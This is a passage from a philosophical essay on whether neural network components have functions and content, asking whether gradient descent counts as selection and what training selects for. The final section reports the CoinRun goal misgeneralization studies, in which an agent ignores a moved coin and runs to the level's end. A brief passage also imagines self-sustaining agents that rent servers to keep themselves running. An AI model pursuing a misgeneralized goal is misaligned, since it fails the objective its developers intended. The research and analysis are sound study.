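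Calling a state a "quote type classifier" suggests that it represents something, and so could misrepresent it. Most teleosemantic theories explain representation and misrepresentation by function, and function by history. Ahistorical versions also appeal to function, but they don't explain it by history. Their supporters want to allow, among other things, that an exact copy of a person assembled by chance would have thoughts.

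Information alone can't explain misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for things on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But its states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, because the flip is perfectly regular.

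Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, examines two proposals. Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation. A toad's brain state represents prey if the system that produces the state tends to correct it when it doesn't match the presence of prey. Bence Nanay bases functions on benefit. A state that guides an action represents a feature of the world if carrying information about that feature would improve the animal's fitness. Both proposals depend on what some part of the brain would do, or what effects that would have, and Hundertmark asks which circumstances are relevant.

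Suppose first that the actual circumstances count. On Schroeder's theory, a visual system's states would then represent nothing in complete darkness or after an injury to the optic nerves, because the system couldn't correct them to match its surroundings. But people in the dark can still have visual images and hallucinations, which are surely of something. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with a protected animal whose keepers arrange all its breeding, so that nothing it does affects its fitness. The states that guide its movements would represent nothing. Nanay distinguishes actions from mere movements by whether representations guide them, so the animal couldn't act.

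The theory could instead count what a system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions, which don't include cling film. Similarly, a visual system in the dark would track its surroundings if it had light and healthy eyes. Hundertmark says the standard conditions are those in which the rest of the body works as designed, and that in biology "designed" refers to a history of selection. The ahistorical theory therefore depends on history.

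The argument applies to any theory that bases a state's content on what that particular state, or the systems that produce or use it, would do, if this behavior depends on the surroundings. Hundertmark thinks the most promising way to avoid the argument is to appeal instead to what states of the same type do, although this requires sorting states into types without using history.

Hundertmark writes about organisms, and both Nanay's and Schroeder's theories need changes before they fit a network. A network has no fitness, so a version of Nanay's theory would have to use something like success at a task instead. Schroeder's theory requires a mechanism that corrects the state. Such a mechanism might exist in a system that runs code, reads the error messages and tries again, but it is harder to find in a model that produces one answer with fixed weights.

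With these changes, the first half of the dilemma applies quite directly to networks. The quote type classifier helps close a quotation only because the later attention head copies its value. If someone disabled that head in one copy of the model, the classifier in that copy would stop representing the type of quotation mark, even though it would still respond to the marks exactly as before.

The second half is weaker. An engineer can specify standard conditions without mentioning selection, for instance as an undamaged copy of the released weights receiving ordinary Python code. Copies of a model are also much easier to sort into types than animals are. But the engineer still has to define ordinary inputs. If the definition comes from the developer's documentation, content depends on people's purposes, and if it comes from the training data, content depends on history again. The theorist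 could instead use the inputs the model now mostly receives, but then a change in users' habits could change what the model's states represent. So an ahistorical theory of networks can avoid selection only by relying on purposes or statistics, which need their own defence.

### Functions that keep a system in being

The standard for a system's parts might instead come from the system's need to keep itself going. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) locates functions in systems whose parts help to maintain the whole that maintains them. A heart pumps blood to the body's tissues, including its own muscle, so the pumping helps to explain why that heart still exists, without reference to its ancestors. Pumping is also a standard the heart can fail to meet, since the animal will die if the pumping stops. The account requires different parts to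 make different contributions, which is meant to exclude things like a candle flame. Garson objects that many simple, apparently lifeless systems would still qualify.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) reach a similar view in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* by criticising the selected-effects theory. The first two of their four objections are that the theory can't separate proper functions from incidental ones, or useful traits from neutral ones, such as the redness of heart muscle. They acknowledge that these objections apply only to a bare version of the theory, on which a trait has a function if it is inherited along with its effects. The objections are weak against a version that ties function to the effect selection favoured, since hearts didn't spread because they were red.

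The third objection is that natural selection does no physical work. It only filters traits, while organisms do all the work of surviving and reproducing. Even the surplus synapses that compete in a developing brain take energy to grow. A trait must therefore do something useful before selection can favour it. The fourth objection is that this requirement leads to a regress, because each function would depend on an earlier one for its status as a function.

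A selected-effects theorist can stop the regress by saying that the first useful pumping was only an effect, and became a function once selection had favoured it. That seems consistent, but it means the first heart to keep an animal alive had no function, which is hard to accept if functions have anything to do with benefit.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon instead define function by the work an organism does at each moment against its constant tendency to break down. They compare this work to a projectile's velocity, which calculus can define at an instant even though the projectile covers no distance in that instant. They argue that biological work likewise has a direction (against decay) and a size (the energy spent) at each moment. For example, one could assess the work of keeping a mammal warm against the rate at which its body loses heat.

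Today's chatbots do not maintain themselves. People supply the electricity, replace failed chips and keep copies of the weights. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ChatGPT's existence is not precarious in the way an organism's is, that it depends on human intervention, and that its loss function is external to its operations. The quote type classifier helps to close quotations, but doing so does not help the classifier continue to exist. On this view, the network has no functions of its own, though it can have functions for its users, as a corkscrew does.

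A good chatbot brings in subscriptions that pay for the servers it runs on, but this doesn't mean that the chatbot maintains itself. A popular corkscrew also earns the money that keeps its factory open, and nobody would say that the corkscrew maintains itself. In both cases, the company is the system that keeps itself going.

The verdict could change even if the weights stayed the same. *OpenLife* (2026), which studies language-model agents as a form of artificial life, counts an agent as autonomous in a lifelike way if its own activity contributes to its continued existence. Such an agent might earn money, rent servers, back up its files, and shut down for good if it ran out of funds. A state that tracked its bank balance would plausibly have the function of doing so. Giving customers honest answers would be a function only to the extent that honesty helped the agent pay its bills. García-Valdecasas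 and Deacon might object that technicians would still do the physical work of maintaining the hardware. But animals also depend on work that other organisms do, such as the photosynthesis that produces their oxygen, so the difference may be one of degree.

### Purpose as a way of talking

A deflationist doubts that any of these theories has found a fact about what a network is for, and treats "what it is for" as only a useful way of talking. Conley attributes a view like this to Davies, who holds that when we call something dysfunctional we project our own desires and expectations onto it. Frances Egan takes a related position on representation. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes her as holding that to say what a state represents is to interpret it for theoretical purposes, and that the state has no such content independently of the theorist. Landau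 and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that machine-learning researchers usually talk about representations without an account of what fixes their content, and consider this perfectly good practice until someone draws conclusions about the structure of reality.

The bracket counter supports the deflationist. "Open bracket detector" is a helpful name, but if the researchers had called the component "channel 12", they could still have worked out from the circuit and some arithmetic that averaging would make the model fail on long lists. Their prediction didn't depend on any fact about what the component was for.

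Wu replies that even if content is a matter of interpretation, something must make a system suitable for that interpretation. A deflationist could answer, as Cummins does, that talk of functions is useful where a complex organisation of simple parts explains what the whole can do. The deflationist will find it harder to say how far the view extends. If it covers human brains too, then people's thoughts have content only because someone interprets them, but an interpretation is itself a thought with content. If it covers only networks, the deflationist must explain what brains have that networks lack.

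If the deflationist is right about networks, the selected-effects theory is damaged most. Training would still explain why a state exists, as OpenAI's rewards explained the goblins, but it wouldn't determine what the state is supposed to do. Teleosemantic theories, historical or not, could no longer explain how a network's states can misrepresent anything. The view that designers and users decide what a network is for would be damaged less. People would still want certain things from a chatbot, and a contract or a law could still require a company to provide them, but it would no longer follow that a state inside the network has a function.

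If the deflationist is right, causal-role theorists would lose very little, because they already hold that functions depend on what someone wants to explain. They would only have to stop treating the chosen capacity as a standard the network itself must meet. Defenders of self-maintenance already agree with the deflationist that today's networks have no functions of their own, but they would have to give up the claim that a network could acquire some by starting to maintain itself.

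## Is gradient descent a process of selection?

The selected-effects theory is the only view so far that requires training to be a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is, and Cojocariu agrees, but gradient descent does not look much like natural selection. It takes one network, calculates how to change each weight, and leaves the same network in a slightly different state, without anything reproducing, competing or dying.

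### What a process needs to count as selection

General accounts of selection start from what natural selection has in common with other processes, such as antibody production. As Garson describes it, a newborn animal recombines genes to make a vast number of antibodies with different shapes. When an antibody meets a foreign body that fits its shape, the animal makes many more antibodies of that kind.

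Lindley Darden and Joseph Cain (1989) drew a general pattern from cases like this. The members of some set vary, their differences affect how they fare in their environment, and as a result some last longer or leave more copies than others. David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn (2001) proposed a stricter pattern, which requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with the environment, and the interaction must cause some variants to be copied more than others. Garson observes that the stricter pattern excludes competition between synapses, which do not copy themselves, while the looser one includes it. Garson's own definition of function allows for retention without copying, so it doesn't depend on which pattern is right about natural selection.

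The strict version would also exclude ordinary training. There is only one copy of the network at a time, so no variant leaves more copies than another, even if each update is described as making an altered copy. If gradient descent gives a network selected-effect functions, it must do so by retention.

Almost anything might meet the requirement of retention. Francis Crick complained in 1989 that, at some level of abstraction, every way of forming synapses looks like selection. Garson answers by distinguishing neural selection from neural construction, in which activity builds connections without any selection among them. So training must involve things that compete to count as selection, even if some description makes it sound selective.

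### Rocks on a beach

Suppose rocks of different hardness lie on a beach. The waves wear away the soft ones first, so the hard ones last longer because they are hard. If a feature had a function whenever it made something last longer, the rocks' hardness would have a function. Justine Kingsbury raised this case against theories like Garson's, and William Wimsatt had earlier raised a similar worry about stars, since small stars outlast large ones. Tim Lewens calls such processes "sorting" and gives the example of currents that gather small pebbles at one end of a beach. He concludes that no principle separates genuine biological functions from these imitations.

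Garson replies that selection happens only within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing by competing or cooperating. He counts scattered rocks as a mere aggregate because a rock's chances of surviving the waves don't depend on what happens to another rock ten metres away.

A pile of rocks is harder to dismiss, as Neander pointed out to Garson. When waves rub the rocks together, the hard ones help to wear down the soft ones. Garson borrows a measure from John Matthewson called linkage, which is the number of pairs that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks in a flat pyramid, with rows of four, three, two and one, have 18 touching pairs out of 45, so their linkage is 0.4. Linkage is nearly perfect in the muscles of a newborn rat, where several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre at birth but only one does two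 weeks later. Because there is room for only one, any connection's success means failure for all the others. Garson leaves open whether to set a threshold for being a population, such as 0.5, or to treat it as a matter of degree. On the second option, the rocks in the pile would have functions, but only to a very low degree.

The result depends on where one draws the boundary. Garson estimates that a region of the hippocampus with 250,000 neurons, each in contact with 10,000 others, has a linkage of about 0.08, far below that of the pile of rocks. Garson doesn't see this as a problem, because the relevant population is the small group of connections competing for one target. Likewise, finding small groups of competitors somewhere in a network's training would be enough, even if its billions of weights don't form one population.

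### Looking for the competitors

Candidate answers are the easiest group to find. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several answers to the same question. The software scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (Hoy, Wang and Pan 2026, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*). Suppose a model writes four answers, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If only one is correct, it scores about 1.73. If two are correct, they score 1 each. If all four are correct, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Each answer's success lowers the others' scores, so linkage is perfect.

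The software discards all the answers, but the model keeps a disposition to give answers of the successful kind. This fits Garson's suggestion that trial-and-error learning retains dispositions. It is less clear that the network's parts get functions this way. The same weights produced all four answers, so no weight belongs only to the correct one. But if a part was more active in the correct answer than in the others, the update will tend to strengthen its contribution.

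In pre-training, the possible next pieces of text also compete, because their probabilities have to add up to 1. However, the right piece comes from the training text, not from trying out several to see how each one does.

Connections inside a network are the closest match for Garson's synapses, and they can compete too. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, a and b, and should equal 1. The loss is (a + b − 1)². If a reaches 1 while b is still near 0, the slope of the loss with respect to b is close to zero, so b stops growing, although it could have produced the output just as well.

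Goldstein and Levinstein describe a larger case, in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, addition that wraps around, as on a clock face. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. By about 10,000 passes through the data it had developed a general method, and the memorising parts then disappeared. The training rule also pulled every weight steadily towards zero, so parts that had become redundant faded. This is very like synapse selection, since one way of doing the job lasted and displaced the other. But some parts of a network presumably grow stronger without displacing anything. They are more like connections that Hebb's rule has strengthened, which on Garson's view get no new functions.

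An update does not count as selection just because it takes one of many possible steps, since the other steps never happened and had no chance to fail. A ball rolling down a hill also takes the steepest direction available, and nobody thinks this gives the ball a function. If merely possible rivals were enough for selection, Crick's complaint would be justified.

Finally, developers choose between whole models. Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates for GRPO and kept one, and companies make similar choices between training runs and between versions of a product. This is selection on almost any account, because the models vary, people test them, and usually only one goes further. If the winner is a popular chatbot, its makers run thousands of copies, which arguably meets even the requirement of copying. But there are few candidates, and each contains a huge number of parts. Choosing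 one version over another may explain why a released model has a certain tone, but it can't explain why the model has a part that all the candidates shared.

### Direction and credit

Biological mutations are random in the sense that they don't occur because they would be useful, but gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference, but deny that it matters to teleosemantic theories. They argue that in both cases an optimising process creates a goal, and with it a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing that goal.

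This argument would also give functions to things that have none. A soap film across a wire loop settles into the shape with the smallest area, but a film that is still wobbling isn't malfunctioning. A heart has its function because hearts exist today as a result of what earlier hearts did, and optimisation alone doesn't guarantee a history of that kind.

A better reply, based on this requirement, is that directed variation is a problem only if selection then makes no difference to which traits spread. Suppose a breeder had a machine that produced mostly useful mutations, and bred from the best animals. A trait that spread through the herd would still have spread because of its effects.

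Before immunologists accepted that the body selects antibodies, a leading theory described adaptation without selection. It held that a foreign substance acts as a mould that gives antibodies their shape. Biologists call this kind of process instruction. An antibody made this way would fit because of the foreign substance's shape, not because earlier antibodies like it had been useful. Moulding alone would give it no selected-effect function, though it might have a derived one if evolution had favoured the moulding mechanism.

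Pre-training looks like instruction if we consider only the network's output, because the training text provides the correct answer. Reinforcement learning looks more like selection. Hoy and colleagues describe it as learning from evaluations when no explicit targets are available. But neither kind of training provides targets for the parts inside the network. An update to a connection depends on what the connection was doing at the time. The slope for a connection is the activity of the unit that feeds it, multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the input to the unit that receives it. If the feeding unit is inactive on an example, the slope is zero and that example doesn't change the connection.

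Before the first update, a connection may have been raising the loss, and the update only corrects that. After many updates, though, a strong connection is usually strong because its effects kept lowering the loss, and training would have weakened it if they had started to raise it. This is close to what the existence test requires, and nothing in the moulding theory corresponds to it.

Gradient descent modifies one network and discards no rivals, which Goldstein and Levinstein don't discuss. This difference from natural selection is more serious, because Garson's theory requires rivals. But it rules out only selection between networks, not within one. A kitten also keeps the same brain as it develops, while synapses inside that brain displace one another.

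The gradient also assigns credit to each weight separately. Natural selection is much cruder because it acts mainly on whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread by lying next to a useful one on a chromosome. There is no reason to prefer the cruder method in a theory of function, since it is easier to say what a part is for when the part is there because of its own contribution rather than its neighbour's.

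### One step, two ways

A calculation shows how similar the two processes can be. The loss is again (w − 3)², but w now starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.01. The slope at 0 is 2(0 − 3) = −6, so gradient descent moves w to 0.01 × 6 = 0.06.

Now replace the single network with a large population of one-weight networks. Their weights follow a normal distribution around 0 with variance σ², and none of them changes. Instead, each leaves offspring in proportion to exp(−βL), where L is its loss and β controls how strongly selection favours a low loss. Let σ be 0.1 and β be 1, so that βσ² = 0.01. A network at w = 0.1 has a loss of 8.41 and one at w = −0.1 has a loss of 9.61, so the network at 0.1 leaves about 3.3 times as many offspring. The average weight in the next generation is

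6βσ² / (1 + 2βσ²) = 0.06 / 1.02 ≈ 0.0588.

No network in the population followed a gradient, but the population's average moved almost exactly as far as gradient descent moved the single network.

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price introduced in the early 1970s, shows why. It divides the change in a population's average into two parts:

Δw̄ = Cov(W, w)/W̄ + E(Wδ)/W̄

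Here W is the number of offspring a network leaves, W̄ is the average of W, and δ is the difference between a network's weight and the average weight of its offspring. The covariance term measures the effect of selection and is positive if networks with larger weights leave more offspring. The other term measures the effect of offspring differing from their parents.

In the example, offspring are exact copies, so δ is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. For a normal distribution, the covariance term equals −βσ² times the average slope of the loss among the offspring. The average weight therefore follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ² = 0.01, except that the slope is averaged over the new generation instead of the old. The offspring centre on 0.0588, where the slope is about −5.88 rather than −6, and this difference exactly explains the gap between 0.0588 and 0.06.

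The single network has one successor and no rivals, so the covariance in Price's equation is zero. The whole change of 0.06 falls under the other term, which measures the difference between parent and offspring. By Price's accounting, selection therefore explains all of the change in the population and none of the change in the single network, although the two changes are nearly equal.

Selection also needs variation to continue, while the single network has none and can train without it. One generation of selection reduces the variance in this population by about 2%, so selection would eventually stall without new mutations.

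### Training by trial and error

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for networks of any architecture. Their method mutates a network by adding a small random number to every weight. The mutated network replaces the original if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises, it replaces the original with a probability that decreases with the size of the rise. As the mutations become smaller, the average path of the weights approaches gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. That is half the rate in the population example, because the method accepts all improvements regardless of size, so the size of a change in loss affects acceptance only when the loss rises.

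They then checked the result by simulating a version that never accepts a rise in the loss. This version corresponds to a form of gradient descent in which step size doesn't depend on the steepness of the slope. A network with 90 weights learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs strayed to either side of gradient descent's path, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. The match gets worse as the mutations get larger, and eventually breaks down.

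Whitelam and colleagues emphasise that their method needs only a single network, not a population. By Garson's standard, however, the mutant and its parent form a population, because they compete for one place, like the neurons on the rat's muscle fibre. The 1,000 separate runs are only an aggregate, because they never affect one another, yet their average is what matches gradient descent.

Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradual improvement. Their guess-and-check method draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training data, and starts again if it fails. The networks that passed also did well on new data. This is feasible only for very small tasks, since sorting 20 pictures into two classes by pure luck would take about a million guesses. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success to the networks' architecture.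 Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data usually fits new data as well. The result held with a different loss function, but not with an architecture that lacks this bias towards simplicity.

Guess-and-check is awkward for Garson's account. Each guess passes or fails independently of the others, just as each rock survives the waves or doesn't, so the guesses seem to be an aggregate and the process seems to be sorting. The parts of the successful network would then have no functions. But if the network passed only because a certain part distinguished cats from dogs, that part is in use because of what it did, as much as any surviving synapse is. The order of the guesses matters because the search ends with the first success, but that is the only sense in which they compete. The population condition gives the right answer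 about rocks, but it is less obviously right about guess-and-check.

Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left every weight at its random starting value and changed only which connections the network used. Each connection had a score, and the network used a fixed share of connections with the highest scores. In a large image classifier with random weights, this method found a smaller network that matched the accuracy of a conventionally trained network on ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs.

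This is almost exactly synapse selection. The number of places is fixed, so a connection can get in only by pushing another out, and the connections that stay are unaltered. But the researchers adjusted the scores by gradient descent, which is directed and assigns credit to each connection separately. If this process counts as selection, as it surely should on Garson's account, then neither of those features can disqualify ordinary training from being selection, though ordinary training sometimes lacks the competition for places.

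### Evolving language models

All these experiments used networks far smaller than a chatbot's. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied random mutation to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round tested 30 versions of a model, each with random noise added to all its weights, and scored them relative to one another. One task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 31.2% of these problems before tuning and 66.8% after it. The best result from reinforcement learning with gradients was 55.1%.

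Later comparisons are less one-sided. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. It was far ahead on Countdown for one small Llama model (37.6% against 15.2%). They suggest that differences in implementation or settings may explain the disagreement. Hoy and colleagues found evolution strategies ahead on all four of their tasks after 300 rounds. So mutation can tune a language model, whichever method turns out to be better.

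It is doubtful that evolution strategies are a form of selection, despite the name. After scoring the 30 versions, the software discards them all and adjusts the original model. It moves the weights towards the noise in the versions that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below. In nature, a failed mutant leaves no descendants, but here a failed version can influence the next model as much as a successful one does, in the opposite direction.

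It may be better to see the method as a way of estimating the gradient by sampling. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) supports this reading with a proof about EGGROLL, a variant from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that needs less computation. When the objective is quadratic, EGGROLL's average update recovers the exact gradient. The loss (w − 3)² is quadratic, so weighting mutations in direct proportion to their reward, instead of exponentially, would on average move w to exactly 0.06.

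Real models can reach similar scores through very different changes to their weights. Hoy and colleagues tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn, using both evolution strategies and GRPO. At the first stage, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had, and at later stages the ratio was about 90 to 107. The two directions of movement were nearly at right angles. About 88% of the weights hardly changed under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under evolution strategies.

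Their explanation is that moving the weights in most directions makes almost no difference to the task. The gradient is close to zero in those directions, so gradient descent barely moves the weights along them. Evolution strategies keep adding noise in every direction, and nothing corrects the noise where it doesn't affect the score, so the weights drift at random. The squared distance they travelled was 96.4% of what a pure random walk would produce. This drift also harms the model's other abilities. On a test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies, but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. Abdi and colleagues likewise saw an older skill decline by about 10% while the model trained on a new one.

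Biologists call the same phenomenon neutral drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance. On the selected-effects theory, a trait that spread this way has no function, because none of its effects explains why it is there. So most of the movement in the weights under evolution strategies has no function, even though the resulting model performs well. The movement under GRPO, which uses gradients, is a better candidate for having functions because it follows the slope of the objective much more closely.

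The methods can also favour different behaviour. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies never did this, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because evolution strategies score many similar models, so a trick that works only at one precise setting of the weights does badly on average. Scoring whole models also makes it easier to reward a relation between outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies for this reason, since its objective compares a model's direct answer with a separate answer about what the model knows.

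### The same result by a different process

Suppose, to adapt an example from Elliott Sober, that every child in a class can read well. The school may have taught them all to read, or it may have admitted only children who could read already. Both methods could produce identical classes, but only the second is selection. Gradient descent on a whole network resembles teaching because it improves a single network, whereas guess-and-check resembles an entrance exam because it keeps only networks that already perform well.

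The mathematical results don't remove this difference. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, shows that for wide networks, common training methods approximate Bayesian inference, although the approximation can break down. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and increases the probability of those that fit the data, much as selection did in the population of one-weight networks. But the approximation doesn't imply that the computer tried every possible network. Whitelam's result is stronger because the weights also follow the same average path, but mutants arise and fail along that path only under selection, not under gradient descent.

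Defenders of the selected-effects theory can't argue from such results that gradient descent creates functions. They hold that a network whose weights came about by pure chance would have no functions, even if it were identical to a trained one, so producing the same network that selection would have produced isn't enough. The results do show that critics can't dismiss gradient descent merely because it is efficient or because its updates aren't random. The case for functions has to rest on what happened in training. That case is good for answers that competed for reward and for circuits that displaced others. For parts that grew without rivals, it depends on whether Garson is right to require competition.

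On Millikan's theory, those parts could get functions another way, since a derived function comes from the mechanism that made the product and requires no competition. Evolution could in principle build a mechanism of this kind that learns by gradients. *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection* (Shen, 2025) describes a program that bred formulas for training neural networks, keeping the fittest, and the formulas came to closely approximate the calculation of gradients. If a brain had evolved such a rule, the connections built by the rule could have derived functions even if no synapse had ever outcompeted another.

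Engineers kept using gradient descent because it produced networks with a low loss, and they run it to get such networks. On Millikan's theory, either fact could give the procedure a function, even though the training software has no history of natural selection. The parts of the network that the procedure produces could then have the derived function of helping to lower the loss. This argument works even if gradient descent is not a process of selection. But it makes the functions of those parts depend partly on the people who chose the procedure, which brings Millikan's account closer to the view that designers decide what a network is for.

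## What exactly was the network selected for?

Even if training is a process of selection, several descriptions of what it selected for can fit the same history. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of a frog. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving at the right speed and distance. According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), its eyes are too crude to distinguish a fly from a bee or a pellet. But where frogs evolved, enough of the small, dark, moving things were flies to keep the frogs fed. Selection presumably favoured the frog's detector for detecting something, but that could be flies, food, or small dark moving things.

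The choice determines which snaps involve a mistake. If a frog snaps at a pellet, its detector has given a false alarm if its function is to detect flies, but not if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle exactly what a trait was selected for. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving things around a pond are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at flies then eats as much and leaves as many offspring as a frog that snaps at dark specks. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that the two cases differ only in what would have happened if the flies and the specks had not been the same things, for example if most of the specks had been airgun pellets. Someone who selects on purpose can settle such a question because they have a goal in mind,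 which natural selection does not. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price because that is what she has in mind.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replies that selection for a trait requires causes but doesn't require a mind. His best-known illustration is a toy containing balls of different sizes, with several levels separated by layers with holes in them. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls fall to the bottom, and they all happen to be red. A small blue ball would also have fallen through, but a large red one would not. So there has been selection *of* red balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness only, because size got them through the holes.

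Fodor accepts this verdict about the toy and says that the toy's structure explains it. Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't settle the matter in the same way. Fodor also objects that such mechanisms are too varied to have a general theory, but Sober thinks biology can manage with many separate models, each for a particular kind of circumstance.

Sober has the stronger argument here, and the reply works even better for neural networks, because we can inspect the software that does the sorting. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives loan applicants a credit score. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. If the assessors were always right, judging creditworthiness and matching the assessors would have produced the same scores throughout training. But the loss compared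 the network's output with the assessor's score, so if an assessor had misjudged someone, training would have pushed the network towards the same mistake. Sober's test therefore favours the view that the network was selected for matching the assessors.

Creditworthiness still played a part, since it influenced the assessors. Sober's distinction helps less when the candidates are links in a single causal chain, as they are here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, stayed healthier and had more offspring. Each of these effects helped cause the selection. Likewise, the frog's detector got the frog food by responding to dark specks. Unlike the redness of the balls, neither responding to specks nor getting food is a mere side effect.

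Some philosophers have tried to pick out one link by asking which was essential. If the specks had not been flies, the detector wouldn't have evolved, but if flies had been red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. They conclude that the detector is for flies. Artiga describes how Goode and Griffiths reduced this argument to absurdity. If flies had not helped frogs survive and reproduce, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By the same reasoning, the frog's detector is for detecting things that enhance fitness, and so is every other detector in every animal. In a network, every part would have the function of detecting whatever lowers the loss, so the argument couldn't distinguish one part's function from another's.

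Goode and Griffiths conclude that the descriptions belong to different sciences and don't compete. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects dark specks, and an ecologist can say that it detects flies. Artiga objects that what the frog represents would then depend on what an investigator wants to explain, although teleosemantic theories aim to explain representation without relying on anyone's interests. The objection is much weaker against functions than against meanings. The heart pumps blood by contracting, and nobody needs to choose between these functions. We have to choose only when we want to know whether a particular signal was false.

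### What the frog needs and what its eyes detect

Millikan makes this choice by looking at the signal's consumer, which in the frog is the system that catches and swallows prey. In the past, this system helped frogs survive only when there was food where the frog snapped. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

Neander looks instead at what the frog's visual system responds to. Small, dark, moving things cause it to produce the signal, but nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye. No frog was ever sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. For Neander, then, the signal means that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true when the frog sees the pellet. The signal can still be false, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's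 hand or even its own legs.

Light from the speck also affects the eye, so Neander needs a reason to say that the signal is about the speck and not the light. Her reason is that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the speck, not the other way round.

Both answers have problems. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby. So on Millikan's theory, the signal seems to mean something absurdly specific, such as uninfected food with no crow around. Neander avoids this because frogs can't see infections. But critics argue that her theory has trouble with the perception of distance, because some cues that animals use are correlated with an object's distance without being caused by it.

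The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red of the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk straight towards it. Pietroski concludes that the state is about red. Millikan accepts that it is about snorf, though this seems odd, because what a state represents can differ from what causes it. A tortoise, for instance, may recognise food by its colour even though it needs the food for nutrition.

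### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. The layout varied from level to level in training, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

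The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this "goal misgeneralization" because the network's skills carried over to the new levels while its apparent goal differed from the one that had earned reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often such an agent gets a coin that has moved. Their agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy of always moving or jumping to the right succeeded in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

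Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. Another part of the network, the "critic", estimates how much reward is coming, and the training method used these estimates to train the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the two parts ended up tracking different things, although the same rewards had shaped both.

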